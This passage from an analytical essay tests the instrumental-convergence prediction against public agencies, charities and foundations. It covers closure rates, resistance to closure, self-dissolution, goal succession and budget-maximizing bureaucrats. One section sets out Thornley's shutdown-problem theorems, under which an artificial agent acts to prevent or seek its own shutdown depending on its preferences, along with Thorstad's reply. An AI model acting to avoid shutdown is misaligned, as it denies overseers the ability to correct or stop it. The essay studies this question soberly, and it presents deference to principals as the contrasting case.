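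Even if the pattern is real, it may arise because states give large staffs to the organizations they care about and are less likely to close those organizations, rather than because of anything the staff did. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and claim only to have established a relationship. In their later article, they find that 10 percent of major organizations have died, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. This comparison can't isolate the staff's role either, because "major" means having many members, strong powers or a large staff.

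### Why closure rates don't measure the will to survive

| Source | Population | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies existing in 1923, followed to 1973 | 27 of about 175 | 15% |
| Lewis | US agencies created 1946–1997 | 251 of 426 | 59% |
| Boin and colleagues | New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 | 47 of 63 | 75% |
| Boin and colleagues | Independent US agencies, 1933–2011 | 74 of 142 | 52% |
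| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | International organizations, 1815–2015 | 218 of 561 | 39%, or 21% without successors and mergers |
| Debre and Dijkstra | Sample of international organizations, 1815–2014 | 61 of 150 | 41%, or 24% without successors and mergers |
| Gray | International economic organizations since 1950 | Not a count of closures | 10% dead, 38% zombies |

These figures refute the idea that public bodies are close to immortal. But the closure rate alone does not show whether institutions try to preserve themselves, because it depends on how often somebody tries to close them as well as on how they respond.

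Suppose that in any year politicians try to close a share *a* of all agencies. A share *r* of the agencies under threat resist, and those that resist survive with probability *s*. Agencies that don't resist always close. Then:

closure rate = *a* × (1 − *r* × *s*)

Closure rates alone don't show whether agencies resist, because they depend on both how often politicians try to close agencies and how often they succeed. The rate in Lewis's data, about 4 percent a year, would result if politicians tried to close 4 percent of agencies each year and none resisted, or if they tried to close 8 percent, all resisted, and half survived. Similarly, the 0.3 percent a year in Kaufman's sample could mean that politicians tried to close 3 percent of agencies each year and nine in ten fought them off, or that politicians hardly ever tried.

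Studies of what raises the risk of closure don't show whether public bodies resist. A hostile president might raise the risk by increasing the number of attempts or by making resistance less likely to succeed. A large secretariat might lower it by resisting more often, winning more often, or discouraging attempts. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart because they see only the closures that went through, and an agency that fought and lost looks the same as one that didn't resist.

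An agency sometimes survives because of the legislature's efforts rather than its own, as when a committee chairman saves it while its director stays silent.

### Evidence of resistance

A direct test would need a list of attempts to close public bodies, including failed attempts, that records how each body responded. None of the studies above has one. The closest is a British study by Dommett and Skelcher (2014) of how agencies responded to threats of closure. According to Boin and colleagues, it concluded that the agencies' defense strategies mattered, which implies that at least some agencies had them. Kaufman had no doubt that agencies fight, and called them "active, energetic, persistent participants" in the politics that affects them. He may be right, but most of the agencies in his sample survived, and his count doesn't show how many had faced a serious attempt at closure.

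Individual cases can illustrate how public bodies resist closure and why, but not how often. In the mid-1990s congressional Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, testified that dismantling it would save little in the long term and that most of its programs would continue anyway. The department survived. Her testimony is weak evidence of resistance, because it required very little of O'Leary. She was also a member of President Clinton's cabinet and may have been giving the administration's view rather than defending her department against the people it answered to.

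International officials have sometimes gone further. In 2018 the United States announced that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The agency campaigned to persuade other governments to pay more, and it kept operating. When the United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, officials there also helped lead the response to the budget crisis. Debre and Dijkstra present both as examples of large bureaucracies resisting pressure. Both fit the prediction, since officials worked to overcome a serious threat. But both bodies still had plenty of work to do, so officials would have acted the same way whether they cared about refugees and education or about their own salaries.

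Officials of the League of Nations failed to save it. The League's first response to danger was feeble. Joseph Avenol, the secretary-general, spent the day Germany annexed Austria in 1938 planting trees on the League's lawn. His successor, Sean Lester, stayed in Geneva through the Second World War with a much smaller staff. In 1944, League officials drafted a report to counter its declining image. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, the League's representatives initially had no assigned seats. Member states dissolved the League the following year.

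Dijkstra and Debre treat this as resistance by officials who had few means to carry it out, but Lester's stated motive was closer to goal preservation. He wanted part of the League to survive so that the ideals of international cooperation would outlast the war. Many of his colleagues had left Geneva and become involved in the new postwar institutions, and about 200 League officials went on to work for the United Nations. Their mission and careers could both continue without the League. The case helps distinguish loyalty to an institution from loyalty to its purpose, and a good number of the officials seem to have been content to let the League go.

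The International Refugee Organization is, at first sight, stronger evidence against the prediction. Governments created it in 1946 to deal with the refugees and displaced people left in Europe by the war. In 1949 it had nearly 2,900 international staff, making it one of the largest bodies of its kind. By the end of 1951 it had 677, and in 1952 it closed. Dijkstra and Debre conclude that its staff had no drive for survival, even though refugees elsewhere in the world still needed help.

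This case is limited evidence. Elsewhere in the same article, Dijkstra and Debre mention unsuccessful attempts to expand the organization's mandate, so somebody did try to find it more to do. The organization was also temporary from the start, with a task in Europe that it could largely finish, so an observer could have identified it in advance as a likely exception. It had little power to resist closure because the United States paid more than half of its budget and wanted it closed. The case shows that thousands of officials can work for a large organization without resisting its closure much, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a permanent mandate and independent funding.

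The clearest recent example of resistance comes from the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress created in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation to prevent and resolve conflicts abroad. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the institute to cut its activities to the minimum required by law. In March his administration dismissed most of its board and replaced its president, George Moose. The institute's leaders kept members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, out of the headquarters until police helped the team get in. The leaders then sued.

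In May Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the takeover was unlawful, and the old leaders returned to the building. In June an appeals court suspended her ruling, and the administration took control again. The State Department added Trump's name to the institute in December.

This case meets the conditions for a fair test better than the others. The threat was real, the leaders had the means to respond, and they took on a long public conflict to do so. It counts in favor of the prediction. But their legal argument was that Congress had made the institute independent and the president had no right to take it over, so they were resisting one principal in the name of another. People who believed they were upholding the law could have done all this without caring much about the institute's survival for its own sake. Their response to an act of Congress abolishing the institute would be more telling,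 but Congress hasn't passed one.

The institute's position is still unsettled. Its new name may not last, as Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026) relays a critic's claim that the president's push to put his name across Washington has stalled. Courts are also still considering the wider question of whom a president can remove. In November 2026 a federal appeals panel was considering the administration's bid to remove members of two obscure government boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

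Under Lewis's rules, a change of name alone isn't a closure. A count using those rules could list the institute as a survivor, even though the people who fought to save it lost control of it.

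## Institutions that close themselves or find a new mission

The leaders of the United States Institute of Peace went to court to keep control of it. Other institutions have closed voluntarily, sometimes just after their greatest success. Self-dissolution means that an institution chose to close even though it had money or could raise it, could legally continue, and could have found something useful to do.

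Institutions also end in other ways. In a forced closure, a principal abolishes the institution or takes away what it needs to operate. In a merger, the institution stops existing separately, but its work and often its staff continue inside another body. In a planned expiry, the institution reaches an end date set by its founders, as a commission of inquiry does when it reports and disbands. Real cases can be mixtures, as when a board votes to dissolve but has little choice because a legislature has left it with no money.

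### When closing serves the goal

An agent whose goal would be better served by its own end has an instrumental reason to bring that end about, so self-dissolution is not plain evidence against instrumental convergence. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a theorem about this for artificial agents with a shutdown button. Under six conditions, the agent will try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

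The reason is easiest to see with numbers, although Thornley's proof needs only a ranking of outcomes. Suppose that being shut down is worth *P* to the agent and continuing is worth *U*. An action that leads to shutdown with probability *p* is then worth:

*pP* + (1 − *p*)*U* = *U* + *p*(*P* − *U*)

If *P* is greater than *U*, this rises with *p*, so the agent picks the action that makes shutdown most likely. If *P* is less than *U*, it picks the action that makes shutdown least likely.

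Most of the six conditions, such as having transitive preferences and thinking at least one step ahead, are mild. The least realistic one for institutions is that the agent doesn't care whether it interferes with the button, apart from the consequences. Many officials do care, because they think it's improper to lobby over their own agency's future.

A second theorem in the same paper suggests that useful agents will seldom be neutral about shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in each. If the agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. Similarly, trustees with definite views about how much good their charity does will usually favor either closing or staying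 open.

These theorems don't settle whether an agent will favor continuing or shutting down. The convergence argument adds the claim that continuing is better for a wide range of goals. The most likely exceptions are institutions with bounded goals, which may have little left to do once they succeed.

Suppose a charity has eliminated a disease from its country. If it closes, other charities can use its funds to do 6 units of good. If it stays open, it will prevent the disease from returning, which would do 100 units of harm. The trustees should therefore close the charity if the risk of the disease returning without it is below 6 percent, and keep it open if the risk is higher. At a 5 percent risk, for example, staying open prevents an expected loss of only 5 units. If staying open would only halve the risk, the break-even point would be 12 percent.

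Two trustees with identical values can disagree about closing because one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 10, and there may be no evidence that could settle who is right. This also makes motives hard to judge, because a director who wants to keep a salary needs only a slightly higher estimate of the risk to believe sincerely that the charity must continue.

Like the politicians who delay closing a new agency, trustees may do well to wait, since closing is hard to undo. Suppose the trustees think the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 14 percent, and expect to find out within a year. The average is 8 percent, so closing now would do 2 units more harm than good. If they wait, there is an even chance that they learn the risk is low and gain 4 units by closing. Waiting therefore has an expected gain of 2 units, minus any loss from the delay. So an institution that refuses to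 close this year may be waiting for information rather than trying to survive for its own sake.

### Deciding that the work is finished

The American Anti-Slavery Society debated publicly whether to close. In May 1865 its president, William Lloyd Garrison, asked the annual meeting to dissolve it. The Civil War was over, and Congress had sent the states a constitutional amendment abolishing slavery, though too few had ratified it for it to take effect. Garrison thought that an anti-slavery society had no purpose without slavery, and that its members could join other groups helping freed people.

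Wendell Phillips and Frederick Douglass wanted the American Anti-Slavery Society to continue because they believed freedom would not be secure until Black men could vote. The members voted 118 to 48 against dissolution, and Phillips became president. The members dissolved the society in April 1870, soon after the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race.

The society's 1833 constitution had committed it to seeking equal civil rights as well as abolition, so Phillips had a good case that the work was unfinished. The society closed in 1870, once the condition he had named for closing was met, and this is better evidence of motive than anything said in 1865. Both facts count against reading the five extra years as an organization finding a new purpose in order to survive.

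In terms of the example above, Garrison and Phillips disagreed about the risk of relapse. Even Phillips may have underestimated it, since from 1890 southern states took the vote away from most Black men through poll taxes, literacy tests and similar measures. An aging society of abolitionists probably could not have done much about that.

Freedom to Marry is a simpler case. The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded it in 2003 to win marriage for same-sex couples throughout the United States, which the Supreme Court granted in June 2015. The organization had experienced staff, a list of donors and a reputation for winning. It could have turned to laws against discrimination, which many activists saw as the next cause, or become a permanent adviser to campaigns abroad. Instead, Wolfson and his colleagues spent some months recording what they had learned, then closed the organization in early 2016 because,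 they said, it had achieved the one goal they had built it for.

Same-sex marriage still faced some legal risk after Freedom to Marry closed. In 2022 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court should reconsider its 2015 decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide. Later that year Congress passed a law protecting the recognition of same-sex marriages. Freedom to Marry had less reason to stay open because other organizations could also respond to such threats.

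Both organizations closed when they could have continued, which counts against the prediction that institutions act to avoid closure. A defender of the convergence argument can fairly exclude Freedom to Marry, because anyone could have told from its name that its goal was bounded. The Anti-Slavery Society is harder to exclude, because racial equality was one of its aims and was far from achieved in 1870.

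### Finding another mission

Goal succession means adopting a new mission once the old one is achieved or obsolete. The classic case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, in e-Volunteerism, recounts how the foundation's success left the future of its thousands of devoted volunteers uncertain. The sociologist David Sills studied these volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957) and expected the foundation to find a new purpose, because they had already made it broader than a polio charity.

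*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock 2008) gives an unusually full account of the decision. In 1951, when Jonas Salk was starting work on a vaccine, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to a head of General Motors whose car was about to become obsolete. He asked Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. O'Connor, Glasser and the executive director, Raymond Barrows, considered whether the foundation would have to close. Surveys in 1954 suggested that the public and the local chapters would probably support other health work. O'Connor concluded that closing such an experienced and popular organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

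Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new mission. It was essential that the problem threaten people of every region and class, because the foundation raised its money through small gifts from millions of people. His shortlist was geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. O'Connor, Glasser, Barrows and the virologist Thomas Rivers discussed all four at a meeting in the Bahamas in 1956. They doubted that geriatrics would interest the chapters, although Glasser had identified it as a huge public health concern. They worried that mental illness would leave volunteers with little to do. They chose arthritis and birth defects, and O'Connor announced the new program in July 1958.

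These criteria suggest that the leaders were looking for a mission to fit the organization. But people who cared only about health might have used similar criteria, since an organization can do more good with work that suits its skills and supporters. Glasser also looked for problems that other national agencies were neglecting.

Falling income can't have started the March of Dimes' search for a new mission, though it may have made the search more urgent. The encyclopedia entry *The March of Dimes Foundation* attributes the change of mission to the fall in donations after the vaccine arrived. But O'Connor was already planning the change in 1951, and donations peaked in 1954 at more than $64 million. The charity's own history also describes five years of preparation before the 1958 announcement.

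Staying open strained the foundation's finances. Baghdady and Maddock report that donations fell for ten years and didn't return to their 1954 level until the 1980s. By 1959 chapters in half of the states were insolvent, and they owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care, but he ended the program in 1960. The foundation therefore stopped helping new patients with the disease it was founded to fight while building up programs for other diseases.

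The leaders clearly worked to avoid closure and gave up a good deal to do so, as the convergence argument predicts. But the argument makes this prediction because an agent usually has to survive to achieve its goal, and the foundation had already largely achieved the goal in its charter. The argument therefore doesn't explain why it would stay open to pursue a new one.

One explanation is that the foundation's actual goal had always been broader than polio. O'Connor described the new organization as a "flexible force" against disease, and he had funded general research on viruses for years. Another is that the people involved wanted it to continue for their own reasons. The volunteers valued working together, and O'Connor said he had "started enjoying" running the charity. Sills's account fits the second explanation better, but both may be true.

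There is some evidence that the leaders cared about more than size. In 1964 they left arthritis work to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation, after years of rivalry with its predecessor. The change also helped them. With their own foundation concentrated on birth defects, its donations rose the next year for the first time in a decade.

The Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* uses the March of Dimes to argue that managers should disband an institution once it has fulfilled its mission, rather than enter fields where others are stronger. That argument applies somewhat to the charity's move into arthritis, where another charity was already working, but much less to its move into birth defects. Managers who accept the advice are less likely to behave as instrumental convergence predicts.

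### Officials who helped to abolish their own agency

From the late 1930s, the Civil Aeronautics Board and its predecessor decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what fares they could charge. In 1975 a group of the board's own staff recommended phasing out most of these controls, and the next year the board told Congress that it favored deregulation. President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn the board's chairman in 1977. Kahn gave airlines more freedom over fares and routes, and he urged Congress to take away the board's main powers. In October 1978 Congress passed a law that removed those powers in stages and abolished the board at the end of 1984. The Department of Transportation took over the board's remaining duties.

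Congress forced the closure, but the board's leaders could have fought it. Most of the big airlines and their unions initially opposed deregulation and would have been natural allies. The leaders could also have offered modest reforms and kept most of their powers. Kahn said he went further because competition would serve passengers better than regulation did. If he was right, the board's survival would have harmed the public it was meant to serve, and the case counts against Goal Realization.

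Kahn's conduct, though, is weak evidence about how agencies behave. Carter chose him because he favored deregulation, and he had an academic career to return to. He left the board to become Carter's adviser on inflation in the same month the law passed. The 1975 report is stronger evidence, because the staff who wrote it worked for the agency whose powers they wanted to cut.

The case also illustrates an objection to Thornley's theorem. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that something will go wrong if the agent continues, and because it gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a new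 reason to stop.

Both apply to officials. Some of the board's staff presumably wanted it to survive, but they may have taken the judgment of the president and Congress as evidence that it shouldn't, or thought the decision belonged to elected politicians. An official who complies for the second reason is evidence against Goal Pursuit.

Thorstad concedes that the objection fails for an agent that cares little about what people want. Institutions also vary in how much they care about this, so the objection is better at explaining why some agencies close without resisting than at predicting which ones will.

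### Foundations that spend everything

An endowed foundation is a particularly good test of the convergence argument because it can survive forever on investment income without pleasing donors, customers or voters. Yet some foundations, called limited-life foundations, plan to spend their whole endowment and shut down. This is a planned expiry if the founder set the end date at the start, and self-dissolution if the trustees of a permanent foundation later decided to spend everything.

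The businessman Charles Feeney transferred almost all of his fortune to Atlantic Philanthropies in the 1980s. In 2002 its board decided to spend the entire endowment. The foundation made its last grants in 2016 and dissolved in 2020, having given away about $8 billion. It could have continued indefinitely on a smaller annual budget, but Feeney believed that people with money should use it on urgent problems while they are alive, a practice he called "giving while living".

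Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and earns 5 percent a year after inflation. Its trustees can give away $50 million a year forever, or about 60 percent more, $80 million a year, for 20 years and then nothing. Which is better depends on how quickly the problem is getting worse, and on whether early grants produce benefits that grow faster than the investments would. For example, a vaccine that stops an epidemic now may well be worth more than several vaccines later.

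Bill Gates gave a similar reason in May 2025, when he announced that the Gates Foundation would spend more than $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. He argued that too many urgent problems needed the money for him to hold on to it. The foundation had already planned to close some decades after its founders' deaths, so he was bringing the closure forward. The announcement is weaker evidence than Atlantic's closure because the foundation's leaders still have nearly two decades in which they could change their minds.

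In both cases the donor was mainly responsible for the decision to close. The employees, who stood to lose their jobs, had little power to stop it. These foundations show that a founder with a firm purpose can choose closure, but they are poor evidence of what an institution would do if its staff controlled the endowment.

### Closing to avoid capture

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to distribute federal money to public radio and television. In July 2025 Congress took back the $1.1 billion it had set aside for the corporation for the next two years, which was all of the corporation's federal funding. The Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026) reports that the board voted unanimously on December 10 to dissolve the corporation. The corporation announced the decision on January 5, 2026.

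Journalists differ on who closed the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. McBride's *One year ago Congress killed the CPB* (2026) holds Congress responsible, while the title of MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) attributes the closure to the board. Both are partly right. Congress ended the corporation's work by removing its funding. According to TheWrap's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Votes to Dissolve After Trump Administration Defunding*, the board believed that the corporation couldn't lawfully fulfill its responsibilities without that money. But the board still chose to dissolve the corporation when it could have kept it as a shell.

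Keeping CPB as a shell would have had some value. The board's chair, Ruby Calvert, said she expected a new Congress to address public media's role, and an existing corporation might have been easier to revive than a dissolved one. CPB (2026) said in a press release that it was dissolving to protect public media, and its president, Patricia Harrison, warned that a defunded corporation would remain "vulnerable to additional attacks". According to CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026), the fear was that someone could misuse a dormant body for political purposes.

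The board had reason for this fear. In April 2025 President Trump had tried to remove three of the corporation's five board members, and the corporation had sued to keep them. The United States Institute of Peace was also an example of what could happen to an institution that continued under new control. If the board was sincere, it was putting the corporation's mission ahead of its survival, which is what Bostrom's argument implies an agent should do when the two conflict. The case would then count against the prediction about closure but support the one about mission.

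The choice was easy in some respects, though. The corporation had announced in August that it would wind down, and most of its employees had left by the time of the vote, so hardly anyone still depended on it for a living. It had argued publicly for keeping its funding while there was still funding to save.

### How common is self-dissolution?

Famous cases like these can't show how often institutions close themselves. The nearest available evidence comes from studies of charities that disappeared.

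Hernandez Ortiz (2022), in *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations*, studied a sample of American charities that reported activity in 2003 but showed no sign of it by 2019. She used tax records and online sources to work out what had happened to them, an approach she calls an "organizational autopsy". Her categories include formal closures, informal closures and mergers. She also carried out 36 case studies, which can identify reasons for closing but are too few to give a reliable estimate of how common each reason is.

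Hernandez Ortiz explains why better figures are hard to get. Tax records overrepresent large charities and are poor at capturing changes in their circumstances. Once a charity has closed, its phone numbers and email addresses probably no longer work, so researchers struggle to find anyone to ask. Researchers have also tended to treat closure as failure, which draws attention away from charities that closed because they had succeeded. Mark Hager documented closures of that kind in 1999.

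Research on organizations that achieve their missions is limited in a different way, because those that then quietly close have no members left to observe and are much harder to study. *Nonprofit Version 2.0* (Rakesh 2020) summarizes Sheila Cannon and Karin Kreutzer's work on whether nonprofits disappear or find a new purpose after succeeding, which examines two organizations. Studies like this and Sills's can still explain how goal succession happens.

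In a 2009 Foundation Center survey of more than a thousand American family foundations, 12 percent planned to operate for a limited time, 63 percent intended to exist in perpetuity, and 25 percent were undecided. Among those that had decided, about five in six had chosen to continue forever. This supports the prediction that institutions tend to avoid closing, since a foundation with an endowment is free to choose. But the choice may reflect what families want, such as a shared project for their grandchildren, rather than what would best serve the foundation's charitable purpose.

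A survey like this also undercounts foundations with a planned end, because those that have already closed can't answer. Suppose equal numbers of foundations open each year for 50 years, and 20 percent of them close as planned after 25 years while the rest continue. After the 50 years, only 11 percent of the foundations still open would have a planned end. The share among all foundations ever created could therefore be noticeably higher than the survey's 12 percent.

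Institutions with a secure income, a paid staff and a well-known name probably seldom close themselves. There is much less evidence about small groups, such as a residents' committee that stops meeting once the council agrees to fix the road. If these groups are counted, voluntary closure could be quite common. But most of them have bounded goals and no salaries to protect, so even many such closures would be weak evidence of how a wealthy institution with unfinished work would behave.

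## Whether institutions seek more resources than their work needs

Most institutions decide every year how much money to ask for, and the convergence argument predicts that they will seek more resources than their present work requires. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson gave the best-known example in 1955. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of capital ships the British navy had in commission fell from 62 to 20, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. Parkinson, who was partly joking, thought that officials like having subordinates and make work for each other.

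The figures alone don't explain the growth. Perhaps submarines and aircraft needed more administrators than battleships did. Extra resources may be useful to an institution's mission, its leaders may want more of them, and it may take them at the mission's expense, as a hospital does if it closes a clinic for the poor to win a research grant. The convergence argument depends on leaders wanting resources because the resources are useful. Taking them at the mission's expense suggests that somebody is using the institution for other goals, because an agent that cared about its mission wouldn't make that trade. Such cases therefore don't confirm the argument more strongly, although they may appear to.

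### A bureau that wants the largest budget

The standard model of an agency that always seeks more resources comes from *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968). Niskanen, an economist who worked in defense research, assumes that officials try to get the largest budget they can, as long as it covers the cost of what they promise to produce. They offer the legislature an entire program for a single total budget, and the legislature can only accept or reject the offer.

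In a simplified version of the model, *Q* units of output (thousands of mine inspections, say) have the following benefit to the public and cost to the bureau:

benefit = *aQ* − *bQ*²

cost = *cQ*

Each further unit is worth about *a* − 2*bQ*, which falls as output rises. It is efficient to stop when a further unit is worth just what it costs:

efficient output = (*a* − *c*) / 2*b*

But a legislature that must take or leave the whole program will pay anything up to its full benefit. Officials who want the largest budget therefore expand the program until its benefit only just covers its cost. Setting *aQ* − *bQ*² equal to *cQ* gives:

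bureau's output = (*a* − *c*) / *b*

This is twice the efficient output. If *a* is 100, *b* is 1 and *c* is 60, the efficient output is 20 units and the bureau produces 40. At 20 units, the public gets a benefit of 1,600 for a cost of 1,200, so it gains 400. At 40 units, the benefit and the cost are both 2,400, so the public gains nothing.

Output doubles only if *c* is at least half of *a*. The benefit stops rising at *a*/2*b* units, which is 50 here, and no legislature would pay more for a larger program. If *c* were 30, the efficient output would be 35 units, but the bureau would produce 50, with a budget of 2,500 and a cost of 1,500. Niskanen thought an analyst looking for savings in such a bureau should expect no cooperation from it. Rising unit costs also reduce the excess output. In his worked example, the bureau produces about 167 units where a competitive industry would produce 100.

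Niskanen defends his main assumption, that officials maximize their budgets, with what amounts to a convergence argument, almost forty years before Omohundro's. He contends that a larger budget helps officials whether they care about salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, an easy life or the ability to make changes. He adds that budget maximization should be a good approximation even for officials who care little about money and a lot about the public interest. In his 1971 book, he no longer claimed that a larger budget makes it easier to manage the bureau or to make changes. The claim about salary is also doubtful. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap compared US federal agencies in 1989 and found at most a weak link between an agency's growth and what its employees earned.

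The model assumes that officials want large budgets, so it can't be evidence that they do. Its prediction of excessive output also depends on who makes the offer. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe analyzed possible bargains between a bureau and a legislature, and showed that budget-maximizing officials need not produce too much. In the example above, suppose the legislature knows that each unit costs 60 and makes its own take-it-or-leave-it offer of 1,200 for 20 units. The officials would prefer a budget of 2,400, but they accept because 1,200 is better than nothing.

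Niskanen later gave up the idea that officials maximize the total budget. In a 1991 essay, he accepted that they are more likely to want a large discretionary budget, which is the difference between what they receive and the least they could spend to produce the same output. In the example, this difference is largest at 20 units, the efficient output.

| Who makes the offer, and what officials want | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Left for officials to spend | Gain to the public |
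|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau; the largest total budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Bureau; the largest discretionary budget | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 | 0 |
| Legislature; the largest total budget | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 400 |

Officials want more resources in every row, but the results differ. In the top row, they take too much and spend all of it on the mission. In the middle row, output is exactly right, and they spend 400 on comfortable offices and spare staff, which Cyert and March called organizational slack. Officials take resources at the mission's expense only in the middle row, and an observer who counted inspections would miss it.

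### Officials who would rather have better jobs

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials gain much from a larger budget. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), he criticizes Niskanen for using "budget" to mean two different things. A bureau budget pays for an agency's own operations, while a programme budget also includes money the agency passes on to others. A pensions department might spend 2 percent of its programme budget on its own operations. If pensions double, its officials send out twice as much money, but their jobs stay much the same.

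Dunleavy also treats lobbying for a larger budget as a choice that each official has to make. An official with something to gain will lobby only if:

*p* × *G* > *C*

Here *G* is what the official would gain from the larger budget, *p* is the chance that the official's effort decides whether the budget grows, and *C* is what the official gives up by making the effort. Junior staff may gain a lot from growth, through promotions and job security, but they have almost no influence. Senior officials have influence, but a bigger agency may mainly give them more people to manage.

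A smaller budget can even leave staff with better work. Dunleavy gives the example of architects employed by British local councils. At the height of the public housing boom in 1966–67, they designed only half of the new homes, and private firms and building contractors designed the rest. In Birmingham, the council's architects were left with drafting contracts, supervision and landscaping. By 1973 the housing program was half the size, and council architects designed three-quarters of the homes. They designed fewer homes in total but spent more of their time on the work they had trained for.

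Dunleavy argues that senior officials practice "bureau-shaping" instead of maximizing their budgets. They hand routine work to subordinate bodies or contractors and keep a small office close to ministers to give policy advice, even if they lose most of their budget and staff. On his account, they want policy work largely because they enjoy it, not for what it would let the department do later. This weakens a possible defense of the convergence argument, that influence over policy is a form of authority and the officials are therefore trading one resource for another.

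In *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) tested the bureau-shaping model on a case that seems well suited to it. From 1988 the British government moved much of its administrative work into semi-independent bodies called Next Steps agencies. If Dunleavy is right, senior civil servants should have encouraged this and ended up with more time for policy. Marsh and his coauthors interviewed 77 current and retired senior officials from four departments. More than 80 percent thought that the management role of permanent secretaries, who head the departments, had grown, and none thought that their policy role had grown.

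The officials agreed that the push for the agencies had come from politicians. Some liked management, and some in the Home Office opposed losing the Prison Service. But even opponents generally believed they should accept the change if the government insisted. In Thorstad's terms, this is evidence against Goal Pursuit, since the opponents could see what their department would lose and still left the decision to ministers.

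People tend to describe their own motives generously. Marsh and colleagues quote a critic of interview research who recalled Milton Friedman's remark that asking businessmen to explain their decisions is like asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. Still, several of these officials said they had simply underestimated the reform, and people are less likely to invent an unflattering explanation.

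Dunleavy (2019) has since suggested, in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, that top officials in areas such as defense may supply too much, while those in areas such as welfare may let queues form or cut their budgets too far. If so, knowing that an organization is a government agency isn't enough to predict whether its leaders will seek growth.

### What agency heads want

Researchers have also asked officials whether they want larger budgets. Since 1964 they have repeatedly surveyed the heads of American state agencies, such as health departments and prison services. Wright and Hebert report the results through 1978. In that year's survey, almost 1,400 agency heads replied, 42 percent of those who received the questionnaire.

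| Share of agency heads who wanted no growth | 1964 | 1974 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their own agency | 25% | 15% | 21% |
| In their state's programs overall | 33% | 21% | 53% |

In 1978 more than three-quarters wanted some expansion of their own agency. This is well above the test's threshold of half, so it supports the prediction as far as preferences go. The share who wanted a large expansion, of 15 percent or more, rose from nearly a third in 1964 to almost half in 1974. High inflation probably explains some of the increase, since American prices rose by about 11 percent in 1974, and an agency whose spending grew by less than that could buy less than before.

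California's voters had just passed Proposition 13, which cut property taxes, when the 1978 survey was taken. Support for growth in state programs fell sharply that year, but respondents' support for growth in their own agencies hardly changed. The percentages imply that at least 28 percent of agency heads wanted their own agency to grow while opposing growth in state programs overall. Self-interest would produce this pattern, but so would greater knowledge of the needs in one's own field, since a health director sees patients going without treatment every week and seldom sees a crumbling bridge.

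Other studies have emphasized the minority of officials who don't want their agencies to grow. *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) extended the series to 1998 and found that a substantial share of the agency heads surveyed wanted no expansion. *From Maximizing to Minimizing* (Arapis and Bowling, 2020) used the answers of about 9,500 administrators between 1974 and 2008, and again found a notable number who wanted neither their agency nor the state budget to grow. Governors, client groups, budget rules and the state of public finances all affected which administrators held this view. Both papers refute Niskanen's assumption that officials always want more, but they are much weaker evidence against the convergence argument, which allows for exceptions.

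Dolan's 1996–97 survey of senior career officials in the US federal government seems to be stronger evidence against the idea that agencies seek more resources than they need. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) compared the officials' views with the public's on 15 kinds of spending. Government Executive (2002) reports that officials were more supportive of spending than the public on only two, the environment and foreign aid. Fewer than 10 percent of them wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with 47 percent of the public. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their own department handled, and thought public schools deserved an increase more.

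But the public's spending preferences are a poor standard for judging officials' preferences. Dolan acknowledges that people often ask for more of everything while complaining about government waste, and that officials know better how much the government already spends. An official who wants a 5 percent increase is still seeking growth, even if most voters want 10 percent. Comparing officials' support for different programs is more useful, because self-interested officials should favor their own department's programs over those of other departments. Dolan found little sign that they did.

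Arapis and Bowling also point out that preferences differ from budget requests. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described how agencies pad their requests because they expect cuts. An agency that needs 90 and expects a 10 percent cut has to ask for 100, so its request would exceed its needs even if its director had no wish for it to grow.

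### Managers with spare cash

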